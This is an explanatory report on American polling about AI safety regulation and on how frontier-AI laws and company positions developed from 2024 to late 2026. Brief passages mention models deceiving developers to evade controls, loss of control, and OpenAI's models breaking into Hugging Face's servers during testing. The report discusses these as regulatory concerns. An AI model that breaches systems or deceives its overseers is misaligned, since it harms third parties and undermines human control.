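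Californians were more worried about losing privacy than about the dangers SB 1047 addressed. When Klaus and colleagues asked which AI risks concerned people most, 72% included loss of privacy, 65% spam or fraud, and 61% harm to cybersecurity. Fewer included loss of human control of AI (56%) or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (38%). Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have heard much about the weapons risk. Still, the 77% support for compulsory testing does not show whether people would have preferred a privacy law, and many of them might have.

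The AI Policy Institute tested the effect of wording more directly in June 2026, with eight questions about federal oversight. Support was lowest, at 59%, for government testing of the most capable models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when people chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The institute's conclusion that the majority holds however the question is worded is too strong, because an organisation that favours regulation wrote all eight questions and none was worded as strongly against regulation as the Chamber's.

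The alternatives offered matter as much as the description. When the institute asked people to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When it asked them to choose between the same ban, worded identically, and data centres with safety rules and help for displaced workers, 38% chose the ban.

### Whether people would accept slower progress

A person can want safety tests and still object if the tests delay useful products. Besides Gallup, pollsters that have asked about the speed of AI development include Fox News (Balara, 2025), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

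| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly: 63% | About the right pace: 19%; too slowly: 2% |
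| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast: 64% | About right: 27%; too slow: 8% |

In Pew's survey another 16% were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, so the question's format affected this result much less than it affected support for SB 1047.

But people can think AI is moving too fast without being willing to give something up to slow it down. Gallup's question is better evidence because it did mention a trade-off, though "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or a decade. Nobody had to decide whether a safety rule was worth, say, a two-year wait for a new medicine. Gallup also asked about "maintaining" unspecified rules, and people may be more willing to keep existing rules than to add new ones.

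American opponents of regulation most often object that it would make the United States fall behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, the firm had found similar support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Yet most people in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's development of AI. Because voters want both stricter rules and an American lead, a poll about only one of these will show majority support for it.

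Few Americans seem to rank innovation above safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Klaus and colleagues found that 53% of Californians strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and only 3% strongly disagreed. In the same survey, 70% thought AI important to the country's economic growth and competitiveness, so the preference for safety does not come from a belief that AI has little to offer.

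Polls are less consistent about which age group is most cautious. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to favour a slower pace, and those aged 65 and over were more likely to want to forge ahead. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse in June 2026, when 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The questions were different, and neither result is a safe basis for a claim about young voters' views on regulation.

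### Whether it decides votes

In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked Californians how they would react if their state representative supported SB 1047. It would make 38% more likely to vote for that person and 16% more likely to vote against, while 47% said it would make no difference. This gives supporters an apparent advantage of 22 points, but people are poor at predicting what will change their vote, and many of the 38% would have voted for the same person anyway. If one in ten of the people on each side really switched, the gain would be much smaller:

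3.8% − 1.6% = 2.2 percentage points

The institute described AI in 2024 as "less salient as a political issue than other topics". That helps explain how Newsom could veto a bill that most voters seemed to favour. A governor risks little by rejecting something that people support when asked but rarely think about. A third of Californians also had no view on whether he should sign the bill.

By June 2026, 74% of likely voters in the institute's national survey expected AI to become a more important political issue, though this was a prediction about politics rather than a statement about their own vote. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls at the November midterms were most concerned with economics. That concern can include AI if people fear for their jobs, but voting on jobs does not show support for testing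 frontier models.

Voters felt more strongly about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building them locally. This opposition, like the local ballot measures, does not necessarily show support for safety tests.

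## How law and company positions changed after 2024

Public support for compulsory safety testing changed little between 2024 and 2025, but the law and the companies' positions changed much more. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the most serious attempt at a state safety law for frontier developers, and when Governor Newsom vetoed it, no American state had such a law. By the autumn of 2026, three states did, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules. President Trump still saw no need for new legislation, but most of the argument was now about how strict the rules should be and whether a national law should replace the state ones.

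### The end of the federal rule and the failed freeze

The first changes after the veto loosened requirements on developers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the only federal rule that required frontier developers to report their training plans and test results to the government.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the freeze as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

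Senators' support for state AI laws was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz had negotiated a shorter freeze with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support the day before the vote. Once he had lost, Cruz voted with the majority. The freeze would also have covered laws on deepfakes and on children's use of chatbots, so a senator could reject it without having a view on frontier models. Still, the result left the states free to act, and California did so within three months.

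### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law largely follows the advice of his expert group. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

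Under the Seoul pledge, a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why. SB 53 still lets a developer weaken its safety framework, but requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

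The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The damage figure is twice the one in SB 1047. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

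Few incidents are likely to qualify. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

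When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The breach would therefore have counted only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes. An earlier draft, which the same committee analysed in July 2025, included loss of control that damaged property and might have covered the breach.

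That was one of many concessions to the bill's opponents. Between July and September 2025, legislators also dropped the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but would send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. The California Chamber of Commerce and two large technology associations had by then moved to "oppose unless amended", a milder position than they had taken on SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill.

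California also accepted part of its opponents' argument about conflicting rules. SB 53 prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models, although the state did not want Congress to limit its own power to regulate them.

### New York and the order against state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

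Governor Kathy Hochul did not act until December, and the technology industry lobbied against the bill in the meantime. She first proposed replacing almost all of it with California's text. The compromise she signed on 19 December dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and required developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from large developers, to oversee the law. The office may matter more than the law's wording, because someone has to read a company's framework to notice when the company departs from it.

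President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 eight days before Hochul signed. In it, he told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. In January 2026, the department set up a task force to bring those challenges.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Congress had just declined to pass a federal law that would have made a conflict easy to argue. Lawyers expected challenges to claim that the RAISE Act burdens interstate commerce or unconstitutionally forces companies to speak. The speech claim is awkward for advocates of narrower rules, because a law that mostly requires companies to publish information is more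 exposed to it than one that imposes a duty to take care.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois went further than either state. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's legislators had passed an audit requirement in SB 1047 but dropped it from SB 53. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as verification of developers' key disclosures. Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it does much less about a company that promised too few tests.

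Annual audits also need competent auditors who are independent of the companies they examine. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills to address this. SB 813 sets criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out audits required by state law. Both laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to hire one.

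The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Its concern about duplication is fair, but Illinois had already required audits. Without rules for auditors, a developer could choose the most lenient firm.

The next table compares SB 1047 with the two state laws that followed most directly from it, and with a draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026. The senators had not published a text, so two of the draft's entries are blank. Illinois imposes the same core duties as the other two states and adds the yearly audit.

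| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Senate draft (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Published; a court could find it inadequate | Published; the developer decides the content | Published "in detail"; the developer decides the content | Proof of reasonable precautions on request |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care | None | None | Duty of care |
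| Audit | Private auditor, every year | None | None | Government auditors could test products |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | – |
| Power to block a release | Attorney General could ask a court | None | None | Government could block; the company could challenge it in court |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | – |

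### Europe and Britain

The EU's duties for model developers began to apply in August 2025, before any of the American state laws. A code of practice explaining how to comply had come out the month before, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies.

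Under pressure to cut red tape, the European Commission proposed scaling back the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU agreed on a revision in 2026. The revision mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It kept the duties for the most powerful models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on schedule in August 2026. American opponents of SB 1047 had argued for the opposite priority, with governments regulating uses and leaving models alone.

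Britain still has not passed the kind of law Labour promised in 2024. Companies still choose whether to give Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) access to their models.

### The bills in Congress

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, focused on cybersecurity. Lehane wrote in July that companies were already submitting models before the government had settled its procedures. The reviews gave the federal government back some of the knowledge of unreleased models that Trump had given up in January 2025.

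Days later, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It borrows heavily from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test, the published frameworks and the definition of catastrophic risk. The penalties are much higher, at up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A developer that published its framework 30 days late could therefore owe:

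House draft: 30 × $1 million = $30 million

SB 53, if the delay is a single violation: $1 million

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. The draft was stricter than California's law on audits and fines, but safety groups and House Democrats immediately objected to it because it would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

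Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, because states could no longer add duties in response to a new danger and would have to wait for Congress. Critics also feared that courts would read the ban on state laws broadly, although the draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of models. Carson's objection is stronger against the draft's limits on future state laws than against its immediate effect on frontier developers, who would have faced more frequent audits than in any state. But Congress had passed no frontier safety law by then, while the states had passed several in under a year.

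Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. That test would cover a well-funded start-up with a powerful model but few sales, which a revenue test can miss.

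The Senate negotiators were considering much stronger powers. Cruz, who had wanted to freeze state laws a year earlier, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

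Two years after Newsom's veto, a Republican committee chairman was negotiating over a duty much like the one at the centre of SB 1047. The proposed power to block releases went further than that bill, which would have required California's Attorney General to persuade a judge before stopping a release. Under the arrangement Rozen describes, the government could block a release itself and the company would have to go to court to reverse the decision, though the senators had not settled the details. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever has to prove the case is then likely to lose.

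*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether a model could enable a serious cyberattack or help with biological or nuclear weapons. Like the House draft, the Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

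Former supporters of SB 1047 now wanted more than that bill had contained. On 16 September a coalition that included two of the bill's three sponsors wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Carson's group, ARI (2026), the coalition asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. It also called for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own protocol. The signatories cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons why companies should no longer do so.

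On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the "lame duck" session between the November elections and January. Trump had meanwhile said that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a new law.

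None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes a strong bill more likely to reach the president in 2027, but overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and the Democrats did not win that many seats. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) therefore recommends a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns and that Trump might accept. Londono's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, would prefer such a law anyway, but supporters of a stricter law would also need Trump to accept it or enough votes to override his veto.

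### Why OpenAI asked for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position changed in stages. In August 2024 it told Senator Wiener that safety rules for frontier models should be left to the federal government. It later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. However, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, written two days before the final vote, listed Anthropic as the only frontier developer in favour. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, summarised in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned.

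Lehane argued that AI was advancing quickly and policy had to keep up, citing the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model as one sign. AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, which could speed up the development of the next models. He wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also argued that safeguards are good for business because people and governments will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

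One of his proposals would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed in SB 53. A developer would have to notify another organisation promptly if, during development or testing, a model got past that organisation's security without permission and gained access to its protected systems or data. This rule would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face whether or not anyone was hurt.

OpenAI still prefers federal rules, as it did in 2024. In July, Lehane was still warning about a patchwork of state laws and saying that states should not manage major national security risks. But the company now wants states to pass matching laws in the meantime, which Congress can later adopt for the whole country. It calls this approach "reverse federalism". Three large states had already passed frontier AI laws by July, so having no state regulation was no longer an option.

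Lehane asked for duties only on the few laboratories at the frontier, and explicitly not on start-ups or on open models well behind it. If Congress followed that advice, few small companies would have to pay anything. This weakens critics' suspicion that large companies ask for rules because they can afford them and smaller rivals cannot. The suspicion is more plausible in the case of a young company that is close to catching up, since it would take on the costs just as it became a serious competitor.

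Critics also charge that OpenAI wants a weak federal law to get rid of stricter state laws. Its June plan gives some grounds for this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the plan would first write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

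The duty would then be only as strong as the agency's capacity. Suppose that five developers each submit three models in a quarter and the agency can finish ten evaluations in time:

models released without a finished evaluation: (5 × 3) − 10 = 5

The institute worries mainly that Congress would override state laws before a federal system can replace them. Congress can override those laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the plan relies on tests, definitions and trained assessors that do not exist yet. If those took two years to build, developers would spend two years under no working state or federal law. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system is ready. OpenAI's willingness to accept that condition would be a good test of its motives.

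OpenAI's September statement is more accommodating. Lehane did not ask Congress to override the states, said that common standards should not freeze requirements, and promised to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have written them differently. He also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, but this is weak evidence that the company's position has changed, because both bills had already passed the legislature and Newsom signed them the same day. Supporting a demanding bill before a close vote would be much stronger evidence.

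### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had publicly asked for more than OpenAI. Under the framework it published in June 2026, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company then faced the same suspicion as OpenAI.

Under that text, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would have fallen on the government, as it did in SB 1047, and imminence would have been hard to show for a danger that may take months to appear. Outside evaluators who tested models would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic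 replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

A developer's draft bill is better evidence of what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive, because legislators negotiate over the text in front of them. The episode does not show that Anthropic's public position was insincere, since a company may circulate a modest bill because it thinks a stricter one cannot pass, especially with a hostile president. OpenAI's and Anthropic's federal proposals both included some preemption, the provision safety groups most wanted to keep out.

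### A limit on how capable models may become

The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with how developers manage risk, and leave them free to build more capable models as fast as they can. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

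Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every laboratory can calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three successive tokens. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no model may go below without the agreed safeguards.

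Perplexity has an advantage over training computation because it measures what the training achieved. A more efficient method lowers the score even if the number of operations stays the same. But everyone would have to test on the same text, which no model could have seen in training, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Much of a modern model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. This stage can make a model far better at breaking into computer networks without making it any better at predicting text. Kaplan warned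 that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that their models could then become more dangerous while still complying with the limit.

He objects to the measure used, which doesn't weaken the case for agreed limits. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing the difficulty of acting alone, a problem that a shared limit is meant to solve. But the limit Altman and Brockman described would be an agreement among companies. Each company would still gain by being the first to exceed it, and would face no fine or court order for doing so unless a government enforced the agreement.
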